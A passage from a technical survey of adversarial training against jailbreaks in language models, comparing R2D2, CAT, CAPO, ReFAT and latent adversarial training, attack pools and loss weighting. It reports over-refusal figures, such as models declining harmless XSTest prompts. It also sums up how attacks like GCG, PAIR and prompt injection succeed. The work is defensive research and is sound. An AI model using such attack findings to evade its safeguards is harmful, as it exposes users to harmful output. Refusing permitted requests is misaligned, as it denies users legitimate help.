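However, these runs made few passes over each attack. The largest models trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. Under the researchers' sampling rule, the average attacked example came up about three times in the shortest runs and four times in the longest, although recent and difficult examples came up more often. By comparison, robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 typically took about 100 epochs to appear. The FAR.AI runs show that robustness can improve steadily over a short run, but they are weak evidence about a much longer one.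 Even after these gains, no model reliably resisted a version of the attack that put its string at the start of the prompt instead of the end.

In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) made more passes over their data. They trained BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Before training, they swapped words in each sentence until one more swap would have changed BERT's classification. They reused these altered sentences in every epoch, but each time they also ran a new continuous attack, which shifts the vectors that represent the words inside the model.

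Robust accuracy rose slowly over the ten epochs. The finished model classified 52.5% of sentences correctly under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, compared with 32.8% for ordinary BERT. Its clean accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 92.4% for BERT. The epoch-by-epoch curve covers only robust accuracy, so it doesn't show whether clean accuracy dipped and recovered during training.

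In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the cycle of attack and training 100 times. Their attack searches for a short phrase that can be placed before any negative review to make a sentiment classifier label it as positive. In their best run, accuracy rose from 3.0% to 48.8% on attacked reviews and from 82.5% to 83.9% on clean reviews.

Accuracy trended upward but fluctuated a lot from round to round, so the last checkpoint in such a run may not be the best one, even without any lasting decline. Both accuracies were measured only on negative reviews. They would therefore improve if the classifier started labeling too many reviews "negative", and they would not show the resulting errors on positive reviews.

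Whether robustness appears to fall late in training can also depend on how it is measured. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes text classifiers trained on new attacks in every epoch. The attack's success rate gradually fell, so by that measure the classifiers kept getting more robust. But the share of words that a successful attack had to replace rose at first and later began to fall, which looks like a late loss of robustness. The share probably fell because training had blocked the attacks that needed many replacements, so most of the remaining successful attacks needed few. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, accuracy on clean text also gradually fell and did not recover.

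### Chat models and AI agents

Robustness changed in opposite directions in two chat runs described earlier. The Llama models that Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained for *Command-V* became easier to attack late in the run, while the Qwen2.5 model of Akhondzadeh and colleagues kept gaining robustness as it regained a little compliance.

Newer methods train an attacking model alongside the defender. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi and colleagues compared the original model with the defender after one cycle of this training. They used a harm score that gives more weight to specific and convincing answers. Across five kinds of attack that the defender had not trained on, its average harm score was 43.2% lower than the original model's. But because they compared only the start and end of the cycle, we can't tell whether robustness peaked in between.

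In the largest such run, at OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained an attacker against a varied group of defenders, mainly on prompt injection. The attacker earned a reward for each valid success, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, which discourages them from simply refusing. During the run, the defenders became more robust to direct prompt injections (attacks in the user's own message) that they had not trained on.

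The attacker's success rate during this kind of training is a poor measure of the defender's robustness, because the attacker is learning too. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), for instance, the success rate rose from 0.042 to 0.401 over training. To tell whether the defender has become weaker, researchers have to test its checkpoints against the same attack.

A few checkpoints may not be enough to show whether robustness has declined or when it peaked. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports an average score of 0.806 on one evaluation across eight checkpoints, with a spread of 0.071. Two of its Llama checkpoints come from about step 200, so the spread may reflect differences between runs rather than changes within one. If chance can move a score by about 0.07, a single lower score late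 in training is weak evidence of a decline. The four checkpoints of continuous adversarial training in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) are also too few to locate a peak precisely.

### What separates the runs

The table compares these results. "New" means the researchers kept searching for attacks as the model changed, and "fixed" means they prepared the attacks before training.

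| Run | Attacks in training | Points measured | Robustness late in the run | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, translation | Fixed | 2 | Fell slightly | Partly recovered |
| Tan and colleagues, questions | Fixed | 2 | Rose, mostly on unanswerable questions | Recovered overall |
| Howe and colleagues, classification | New, kept in a pool | Up to 60 | Rose | Level or rising |
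| Zhu and colleagues, classification | Fixed words, new continuous attacks | 10 | Rose slowly | Reported at the end |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues, classification | New | 100 | Rose, with large swings | Reported at the end, negative reviews only |
| *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, classification | New | Several | Rose, by success rate | Fell on IMDB |
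| Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, chat | Fixed | Several | Fell | Over-refusal reported before and after |
| Akhondzadeh and colleagues, chat (Qwen2.5) | New | Several | Rose | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Wallace and colleagues, AI agents | New | Many | Rose | Task completion is part of the reward |

In both cases where robustness fell, the researchers had fixed the attacks before training began. Researchers did not report a late fall in any of the five cases where they used new attacks throughout training. This suggests that training on fixed attacks contributes to late falls, but two cases can't establish it. SpanBERT was also trained on fixed attacks, and its robustness did not fall. The runs also differ in their models, tasks and lengths.

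The number of passes over the data also does not distinguish the cases where robustness fell from those where it rose. By the fourth epoch, the translation model had seen each sentence 20 times, counting the altered versions. SpanBERT also trained for four epochs on five versions of each example. Zhu and colleagues trained for ten epochs on three versions of each sentence, so their model saw each one 30 times, and robustness still rose.

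The effect of ordinary data is harder to assess because almost every run included some. In classification and translation, ordinary and attacked inputs require the same kind of answer, so training on one does not conflict with training on the other, as it can in a chat model. The steady classifier results are therefore only weak evidence about a chat model trained with a utility loss.

Training on ordinary data alone can reduce robustness, even in classifiers. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) fine-tuned ten models on ordinary tasks, with no attacks in the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) rose in 42% to 100% of the training sequences, depending on the model. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-2 became 3.67% more accurate on average, and its ASR rose by 20.4%. The utility loss could have a similar effect if it dominates late in adversarial training.

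### Why product releases are not checkpoints

A company's new model can be easier to attack than the previous one even if robustness did not decline during either model's training. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated jailbreaks against three Anthropic models and found that the newest was the least robust. The developer may have changed the underlying model, the training data or the balance between refusing and helping, any of which could alter robustness.

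The company also chooses which checkpoint to release, so each product provides evidence about at most one checkpoint from its training run. In Franco's comparison, the newest release was also tested against a different attacking model from the others, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Two runs of the same method can differ in a way that resembles a late decline. Dékány and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models hardened with latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal states. One was a published model, and the other was their attempt to reproduce it with the public code. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the published model and 67.5% against the retrained one. The retrained model also answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts, 84.4% compared with 63.6%. In a late decline, a later checkpoint would likewise be more helpful and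 less robust than an earlier one.

### How common the late decline is

Robustness fell late in two of the nine cases in the table, but neither case shows the full pattern, in which the ASR rises late while benign compliance recovers at the same checkpoints. The translation model could not over-refuse, and the *Command-V* measurements do not show how much the Llama models were refusing when they resisted attack best. No published run of adversarial training on a chat model appears to show the full pattern.

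A late decline is therefore possible, but most measured runs do not show one. This is not strong evidence that late declines are rare in chat models, because five of the seven runs without a decline trained classifiers or a question-answering model, and several runs were short or had few measurements. Researchers are also more likely to publish a training method that worked, and may have shortened or adjusted runs that went badly. A team training its own chat model has no good basis for assuming either that the last checkpoint is the most robust or that an earlier one is better.

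## Keeping and refreshing a pool of attacks

Adversarial training needs attacks on the current model, but strong attacks on a language model are slow to find. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG took about 20 minutes to build a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. A full attack usually takes 500 steps, each of which uses a gradient to suggest token swaps, tries 512 of them and keeps the best. A training run of 500 updates with eight new attacks per update would need 4,000 attacks, or more than 1,300 GPU-hours if each attack takes 20 minutes on one GPU.

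Developers can avoid most of the work of generating new attacks after each update by keeping a persistent attack pool, a stored set of attack prompts that they improve a little at a time throughout training. One update changes the weights only slightly, so an attack that worked before the update will probably still nearly work after it, and a few more GCG steps may be enough to repair it. Many attacks in the pool are out of date at any given moment, though, which could contribute to a late fall in robustness.

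### Free adversarial training

The idea of carrying attacks over comes from work on image classifiers. An attack such as PGD computes a gradient at each step to change the pixels, and training then computes another to update the weights. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that one backward pass can produce both gradients.

Their method trains on the same batch of images several times in a row. Each repeat uses a single backward pass to update the weights and strengthen the attack, starting from the previous repeat's attack. They divided the number of epochs by the number of repeats, so a whole run took about as much compute as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was 7 to 30 times faster than other strong forms of adversarial training.

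Only half of this trick works on text. A language model developer can carry attacks over from one update to the next, but has to run the search separately. An image attack can shift pixels a small distance in whatever direction the gradient points, while a text attack has to swap one token for another. The gradient gives only a rough indication of which swaps might help, so GCG has to run the model on each candidate.

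### How R2D2 works

Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) around such a pool. They started from Mistral 7B, a base model that had not yet learned to chat, and used a pool of 180 attacks. Each entry pairs a prompt with the harmful answer that the prompt is meant to bring out. Every update goes through these steps:

1. Draw eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current weights, and store the improved version.
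3. Compute the away and toward losses on the eight attacks, which push the model from the harmful answer to a refusal, and the utility loss on ordinary conversations.
4. Update the weights once, using the combined loss.
5. After every 50th update, reset 20% of the pool, so that 36 attacks start again from scratch.

The run lasted 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

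On average, each place in the pool comes up once every 180/8 = 22.5 updates. Because the draw is random, some attacks go much longer without being drawn, and about 10% of them never come up in any given stretch of 50 updates.

GCG takes 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 steps over the whole run, or about 111 for each of the 180 places in the pool. Nine resets take effect before the run ends, each replacing 36 attacks, so 180 + (9 × 36) = 504 attacks share those steps, averaging about 40 each. About 24 of the original 180 attacks should survive every reset, but even they get only about 111 steps each, less than a quarter of a full attack at test time. Some of those steps go to adapting the attack to weights that have changed since it was last updated.

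The same calculation works for any pool. Between two resets, the pool receives $nmL$ GCG steps and then loses $KN$ attacks, so in a long run the average attack has received this many steps when it is discarded:

$$\frac{n\,m\,L}{K\,N}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacks per update, $m$ is the number of GCG steps each receives, $L$ is the number of updates between resets, $K$ is the fraction reset, and $N$ is the size of the pool. The published settings give 56 steps. The actual run averaged 40 because it ended before most attacks had received that many.

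Xhonneux and colleagues list different settings for R2D2, with 2,000 updates and 32 attacks per update. Each place in the pool would then come up every 5.6 updates, and the average attack would get about 200 steps, so the pool would be much fresher. They took the batch size from the code released with *HarmBench*, which may have used different settings from the paper, but they give no source for the 2,000 updates. These settings are hard to reconcile with a 16-hour run. At the 1,568 seconds per update that Xhonneux and colleagues measured on one A100, 2,000 updates would take 871 GPU-hours, almost seven times what Mazeika and colleagues report.

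The difference also affects how R2D2's compute compares with that of newer methods. Xhonneux and colleagues' headline figure, that R2D2 needs 299 times as much compute as one version of their method, assumes the larger settings. With 500 updates and eight attacks, the same formula gives a ratio of about 19.

### What R2D2 achieved

The R2D2 model resisted long attacks even though its training attacks were short. Mazeika and colleagues measured a GCG attack success rate (ASR) of 5.9% against it, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG still could not make the harmful answer likely when they ran it for more steps against the finished model.

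The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. Averaged over all the attacks in *HarmBench*, R2D2 came third, behind both Llama 2 models. When Xhonneux and colleagues retested it on 40 requests, GCG never succeeded, but PAIR succeeded on 60% (the text of their paper says 40%). For Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base, the rates were 75% for GCG and 87.5% for PAIR.

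On MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. The loss in helpfulness looks larger against Zephyr 7B, which Mazeika and colleagues call the natural comparison. In MT-Bench runs by Xhonneux and colleagues, Zephyr scored 7.28 and R2D2 scored 5.74. Part of that gap may come from Zephyr's extra stage of preference training. MT-Bench also barely measures refusals, and the R2D2 model refused many harmless requests in its normal chat format.

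### How a pool could cause a late decline

Suppose the quiz chatbot's pool contains the unfinished sentence "The answer is a ..." and a French version of the question. Once the chatbot learns to decline both, it has nothing more to learn from the pool. If a later update makes it answer when asked in Italian, training will continue without any attack in the pool that exposes the new weakness.

Real pools could go wrong in this way because their attacks lag behind the weights. The lag follows from the settings, but the harm is conjecture. R2D2 improves every attack for five steps just before using it, so the lag matters only if five steps are too few to make up for it. Five steps may be enough early in training, when the model is easy to attack, but too few later.

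The attacks in the pool may also become alike. If one kind of string works on many requests, GCG can find it repeatedly, and the model then trains against 180 versions of the same attack. Mazeika and colleagues reset part of the pool to keep the attacks diverse, but they do not show that the attacks would otherwise have converged. R2D2's weaker results against PAIR don't show this either, because a model trained against 180 very different GCG attacks could also be vulnerable to PAIR.

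A pool can lose its effect even if its attacks stay varied. Once the model refuses an attack with near certainty, the refusal terms hardly change the weights, which follows mathematically from how the losses are defined. This probably happened late in the R2D2 run, because if long GCG attacks struggled against the finished model, five steps must often have achieved very little. The 36 attacks that follow each reset are weaker still, since they get only five steps from scratch before their first use. The utility loss may then wear down the model's robustness, but this is conjecture. A robust model would also produce a pool full of failed attacks, so such a pool doesn't by itself show that robustness is falling.

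Finally, a discarded attack may start to work again. After a reset, nothing in training checks that the model still resists the 36 attacks removed from the pool. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a robust image classifier on a new type of attack made it less robust to earlier types. Swapping one GCG string for another is a much smaller change than switching to a new type of attack, so R2D2 may forget less, or hardly at all.

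Resets therefore help robustness by keeping the pool from filling up with similar attacks, but hurt it by removing attacks that would have reinforced what the model learned earlier.

### Resets, pool size and old attacks

Changing the reset rate requires no extra computing, because GCG takes the same number of steps in total. If R2D2 reset 50% of its pool each time instead of 20%, attacks in the pool would average 22 steps each in the long run, down from 56. The pool would be more varied, but its attacks would be weaker. A lower reset rate would have the opposite effect.

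Pool size involves a similar trade-off. A pool of 40 attacks with no resets would give each one 500 steps over the run, as many as a full attack. But the model would train on at most 40 harmful requests, and each would come up 100 times. Robust overfitting appeared on CIFAR-10 after about that many passes, although here the attack on each request would keep changing. Mazeika and colleagues do not report how they chose 180 attacks or a 20% reset, so those numbers are only a reasonable starting point.

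A stored attack prompt takes up almost no space, and training on it again takes the same compute as training on any other example. Improving it with five GCG steps, by contrast, takes more than 2,500 runs of the model. A team could therefore mix some discarded attacks into every batch with little extra compute, and this is the most direct protection against forgetting.

Howe and colleagues kept every attack in their classification runs, but they did not compare this with discarding some, so it is unclear whether keeping them all contributed to the steady gains. Repeating old prompts also risks the model memorising them.

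Some developers add attacks to the pool in rounds. Mazeika and colleagues describe a method by Ge and colleagues (2023) that generates new attacks four times during training. The attacks stay fixed between rounds while the weights change, so they lag further behind the model than in R2D2. But the team can use stronger attacks, because it needs far fewer of them. At 20 minutes each, 200 full GCG attacks would take about 67 GPU-hours per round. The breaks between rounds are also natural points to save and test a checkpoint.

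In the most extreme case, the pool never changes. Jain and colleagues (2023) trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, and Mazeika and colleagues cite this as a negative result. This is consistent with the two late falls in robustness described earlier, which also involved fixed attacks, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of refreshing the attacks.

### Fresh attacks at every step

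A continuous attack avoids stale attacks. It shifts the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model, so it can follow the gradient directly, as an image attack does. Xhonneux and colleagues compute a new attack for every harmful example at every update, in ten steps. Each step takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the prompt, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. An update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2, although their R2D2 batches contained four times as many attacks. In a preliminary experiment, even a single attack step gave comparable robustness to GCG.

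In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also shifted the model's activations, the vectors it computes in its inner layers. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes.

The saving in GPU time is smaller than the saving in passes, however, because a GPU can test many GCG candidates at once. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their method used only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. When they combined it with R2D2, training became unstable.

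These attacks are always up to date, but no user can send them. A shifted vector usually matches no actual token, so a model might learn to resist shifts that no prompt could cause and fail to resist some that a prompt could. Results so far suggest that a good deal of the robustness carries over to real prompts.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the same training data. The paper's own method, ReFAT, removes a refusal-related pattern from the model's activations. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B Instruct, with ASRs measured on 400 harmful requests and benign compliance on 100 XSTest prompts.

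| Training | Forward/backward passes per example | GCG ASR | PAIR ASR | ASR of human-written jailbreaks | Benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.5% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Refusals only, no attacks | 1/1 | 57.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 2,566/6 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Continuous attacks | 11/11 | 19.9% | 45.7% | 10.1% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 1.5/1 | 16.6% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 88.4% |

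Training with R2D2 or continuous attacks made models much more robust to GCG. Against PAIR, neither was clearly better than training the model to refuse plain harmful requests, given a sampling error of about 2.5 points. Fresh attacks made little difference against PAIR, which suggests that the kind of attack used in training matters at least as much as how recently it was generated.

The comparison probably favours ReFAT, because Yu and colleagues tuned its settings but used the published defaults for the other two methods. R2D2 did especially badly on Llama 3 8B, where it lowered the success rate of GCG attacks only from 27.1% to 22.5%. Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests, and if R2D2's pool kept its published size and schedule, only about 500 of them would have entered the pool.

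### ReFAT's refresh schedule

ReFAT relies on a pattern that Yu and colleagues call the refusal feature. At each layer $l$, it is the difference between the model's average activation on harmful prompts and its average activation on harmless ones:

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_l(x)$$

Here $H$ and $B$ are samples of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and $h_l(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$. Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of successful jailbreaks all moved the activations roughly opposite to $r_l$, which made harmful requests look harmless to the model. When they restored the feature, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. ReFAT subtracts the feature from the activations on about half of the training steps and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

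The feature changes as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps. That takes 64 extra forward passes per four batches of 32 examples, or half a pass per example, and no extra backward passes. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT takes 1,700 times less computation than R2D2, which matches the ratio for forward passes alone. With backward passes included, their figures give a ratio of about 1,030. Their experiments to choose the layers and the share of attacked steps did not vary the refresh interval, so a longer interval might have worked just as well.

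ReFAT's attacks are never more than a few steps old, but they are all of one kind. Some GCG attacks still worked on the trained Llama model by pushing it into Italian or slang. The harmless prompts that defined the refusal feature were mostly in standard English, and the paper suggests using more varied ones.

Yu and colleagues also report that, in an early experiment, training for one epoch gave the best robustness, while training for longer led to overfitting and a higher average ASR. If this is right, robustness can fall with longer training even when the attacks are nearly always fresh, so a stale pool cannot fully explain late declines. ReFAT refreshes the attack but reuses the same harmful requests, which the model could have memorised. The evidence is slight, though, because they give no figures and tuned their methods on about 40 requests, where an ASR of 20% has a sampling error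 of about six percentage points.

### Regularised training on new attacks

A team that keeps finding new kinds of attack could also add a penalty that protects what the model has already learned. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* does this for image classifiers by penalizing the distance that an attack moves the model's logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The paper proves that if two attacks each move the logits only a little, the model's robustness to the two cannot differ much. A model that learns to keep its logits steady under a new attack is therefore less likely to lose its resistance to an old one. In experiments on three image datasets and over 100 combinations of attacks, the penalty improved robust accuracy and added little training time.

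A similar penalty might suit a chat model, because a harmful request and its jailbroken version should both lead to a refusal. Developers would have to compute the penalty only on requests that the model already refuses, or it would train the model to comply with both versions. The penalty could also make the model worse at answering harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Replaying discarded attacks takes about as little compute as the penalty and is simpler to try first.

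## Weighting the refusal and helpfulness losses

New attacks help only if the training loss still responds to them. Some terms in the loss shrink as the model becomes safer and others do not, so the balance between refusing and helping can shift during a run even if the developer changes no settings.

### The combined loss

Take one harmful request that an attacker has disguised. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, and $q$ the probability that it gives the prescribed refusal. Most methods minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

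$$L = \alpha_t\,(-\log q) \;+\; \alpha_a\,L_{\text{away}} \;+\; \alpha_u\,L_{\text{utility}}$$

The toward loss, $-\log q$, is large when a refusal is unlikely, and the away loss rises with $p$. The utility loss measures how poorly the model predicts good replies in ordinary conversations. The weights of these three losses are $\alpha_t$, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_u$.

R2D2 uses $-\log(1-p)$ as its away loss, while CAT, the continuous adversarial training method of Xhonneux and colleagues, uses $\log p$, which they call an unlikelihood loss. Both fall as the harmful answer becomes less likely, but they behave very differently once $p$ is small.

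For CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues set the toward and away weights to 0.5 and the utility weight to 1, which they say are R2D2's weights. They also trained on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. If the code averages the loss over the whole batch instead of averaging each kind of example separately, this mix also makes the utility loss count seven times as much.

### Why some terms fade

The gradient of a loss shows how strongly training pushes on the model. To compare the terms, write $p$ as a sigmoid of a score $s$, so that a higher score makes the harmful answer more likely:

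$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

The chain rule then gives the gradient of each away loss:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p, \qquad \frac{d}{ds}\big[\log p\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

As the model becomes safe, R2D2's push shrinks in proportion to $p$, while CAT's push grows towards its maximum. By the same calculation, the toward loss pushes the refusal's score up with strength $1-q$, which shrinks as refusal becomes certain. The table assumes that the model either refuses or gives the harmful answer, so $q = 1-p$.

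| Term | Loss at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.5 | Loss at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2's away loss, −log(1−p) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CAT's away loss, log p | −0.69 | 0.50 | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| Toward loss, −log q | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With both safety weights at 0.5, R2D2's total push falls from 0.5 to 0.01. CAT's total push stays at 0.5 however safe the model becomes, because its two safety terms sum to exactly $s/2$. That loss has no minimum, so it provides no stopping point for training.

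The probability of a real answer is the product of the probabilities of its many tokens. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 80%, the whole answer has a probability of only about 1%. If the code applied R2D2's away loss to the whole answer, the loss would therefore give almost no push, even though the model is still likely to produce each harmful token. Applied to each token separately, the same formula would give a push of 0.8.

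The utility loss behaves differently because an ordinary question has many good replies. If four words would continue a sentence equally well, the best possible model gives each a probability of 25%, and its loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Once the model predicts the conversations as well as it can, the gradients from different examples cancel out on average, even though the loss is still above zero. Until then, the utility loss keeps moving the weights in a consistent direction.

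Using an away loss that fades does not appear to prevent over-refusal. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried $-\log(1-p)$ with continuous attacks, they could not find a setting that kept the model both robust and useful. The finished R2D2 model, which was trained with that loss, answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests written in the style of its training prompts.

### How the utility loss could wear down robustness

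Suppose the utility loss pushes the score of a harmful answer up with a strength of 0.05, because training the model to answer ordinary questions also makes it a little more willing to answer harmful ones. For an attack in the training set, R2D2's safety terms push the score down with a strength of $p$, the probability of the harmful answer. The two pushes balance at $p$ = 0.05. If $p$ rises above that, the safety push grows and brings $p$ back down, so the model cannot drift far on the attacks it trains on.

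An attack outside the training set gets no such correction of its own. Suppose its score rises by 0.01 at every update, starting from $p$ = 1%. After 230 updates $p$ is 9%, and after 460 it is 50%. Robustness would seem to hold for the first half of this period and collapse in the second, even though the score rose at a constant rate.

The choice of optimiser could make this worse. CAT and several related methods train with AdamW, which divides the gradient for each weight by a running average of its recent size. When the safety gradients fade, AdamW scales up the remaining gradient, so even a small but consistent utility gradient can produce nearly full-sized weight updates. A falling learning rate, which Xhonneux and colleagues used in their CAT runs, reduces this effect.

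All of this is inferred from the formulas. Training on ordinary conversations may not make jailbreaks more effective, and training against one attack usually gives some protection against similar ones.

### Does ordinary training erode robustness?

The clearest example comes from image models. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it on new photographs without any attacks. They tested it against PGD every 50 steps up to step 700 and less often afterwards. On Caltech256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary images reached about 90% within 1,000 steps.

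The early rise probably just shows the model learning the task, because a classifier must learn to label a photograph before it can label an attacked version. The later fall is more informative, because the model lost robustness while staying accurate. Li and colleagues saw robustness peak and then fall with all seven fine-tuning methods they tried. They suggest that the model learns faint features that help it classify ordinary images but that an attacker can easily change.

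These models had never trained against attacks, so their robustness at the peak was low and incidental. The result therefore does not show that ordinary training would undo robustness gained from adversarial training. The earlier finding that text classifiers became easier to attack after ordinary fine-tuning does not show this either.

In chat models, training can improve resistance to some attacks while reducing resistance to others. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse plain harmful requests, with a term that kept its answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model. Attack success rates (ASRs) changed as follows:

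| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Before training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% |

The model had learned to refuse every plain request, so its safety terms must have been weak by the end. PAIR worked better than before, as the drift explanation predicts for an attack outside the training set. But GCG was also outside the training set, and it worked much less well. The judge was also unreliable, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the answers it labeled as successful attacks may have been harmless.

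*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports a larger increase in ASR for a model trained with CAT. On 200 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, CAT reduced the ASR of GCG from 58.0% to 19.5% but raised that of PAIR from 11.0% to 31.0%. But the trained model answered only 20% of a set of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 72%. If the utility loss had come to dominate, the model should have refused fewer harmless prompts, so something else probably caused the increase in PAIR's ASR.

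The effect may also depend on the details of the training run. When Fu and Wang (2026) trained the same Llama model with CAT in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, PAIR's attack success rate fell from 24.2% to 13.4%.

None of these chat studies both varied the utility weight and followed robustness through training. They show that training can make a model more vulnerable to attacks it has not trained on, but not that the utility loss causes this or that it happens late in training.

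### CAT, CAPO and latent adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues also developed CAPO, which needs no utility data. It compares how strongly the model favours refusing over answering with how strongly the original model did:

$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{q/p}{q_0/p_0}$$

Here $q/p$ is the trained model's odds of refusing under attack, and $q_0/p_0$ is the original model's odds of refusing the plain request. The setting $\beta$ determines the target for $h$. At $\beta$ = 0.25 the target is 2, which means the trained model's odds should be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original model's. The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would make training push $h$ away from the target.

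The gradient with respect to $h$ is $2\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$, which shrinks to zero as the model reaches the target and changes sign if the model overshoots. This gives CAPO a built-in stopping point that CAT's unlikelihood loss lacks. CAPO also has no separate utility loss that could dominate late in training, but its weight updates could still affect how the model handles other attacks.

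The table shows some of the results. The harmless requests imitate the style of the training prompts, and MT-Bench scores run up to 10.

| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench | GCG ASR | PAIR ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 97.5% | 8.14 | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65.0% | 7.39 | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90.0% | 7.53 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
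| Gemma 2B | None | 100.0% | 5.76 | 70.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 100.0% | 4.64 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 100.0% | 4.58 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 100.0% | 6.74 | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 100.0% | 5.81 | 17.5% | 77.5% |

CAPO did better than CAT on every measure in the table for Phi-3-Mini, but neither was clearly better on Gemma. Each ASR comes from 40 requests, so a rate of 40% has a sampling error of about eight percentage points. The runs also differed in more than the loss. CAPO trained for 20 epochs and CAT for five, and on Phi-3-Mini the listed limit on attack size was 0.05 for CAPO and 0.3 for CAT.

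The attacks used in training clearly mattered. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same kind of loss but no attacks, GCG's ASR fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40. On Phi-3-Mini, it rose by the same amount.

They then trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying $\beta$ and the limit on the attack, $\varepsilon$. As a rough measure of robustness they used the GCG loss, which is high when the attack fails to make the harmful answer likely. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 produced a more useful but less robust model. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from about 25% to 38%, while the GCG loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8. This fits the formula, because a larger $\beta$ sets a less demanding target.

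The paper gives conflicting accounts of the effect of $\varepsilon$. In the main text, larger attacks are associated with more robustness and less usefulness. The appendix describes the opposite. As $\varepsilon$ increased from 0.0125 to 0.1, the GCG loss fell from 14.9 to nearly 0, and MMLU rose from 0 to about 39%. The main text is probably right, since Fu and Wang found that the helpfulness of Vicuna 7B trained with CAT fell quickly as they increased $\varepsilon$.

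Latent adversarial training, the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, also uses toward and away losses. For Llama 2 7B, they attacked inner layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once. Their attack minimises the training loss with the harmful answer and the refusal swapped, so it makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. CAT's attack is optimised only to make the harmful answer more likely.

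An attack that also suppresses refusals should keep $q$ lower during training, so the toward loss should fade more slowly. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest computing such an attack separately for CAT's toward loss, but they leave this to future work because of the extra computation.

Sheshadri and colleagues also compared their targeted attack with an untargeted one, which steers the model away from the desired answer. The resulting models were about equally robust to some attacks, but those trained with the untargeted attack did much worse against others.

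### Cut-offs

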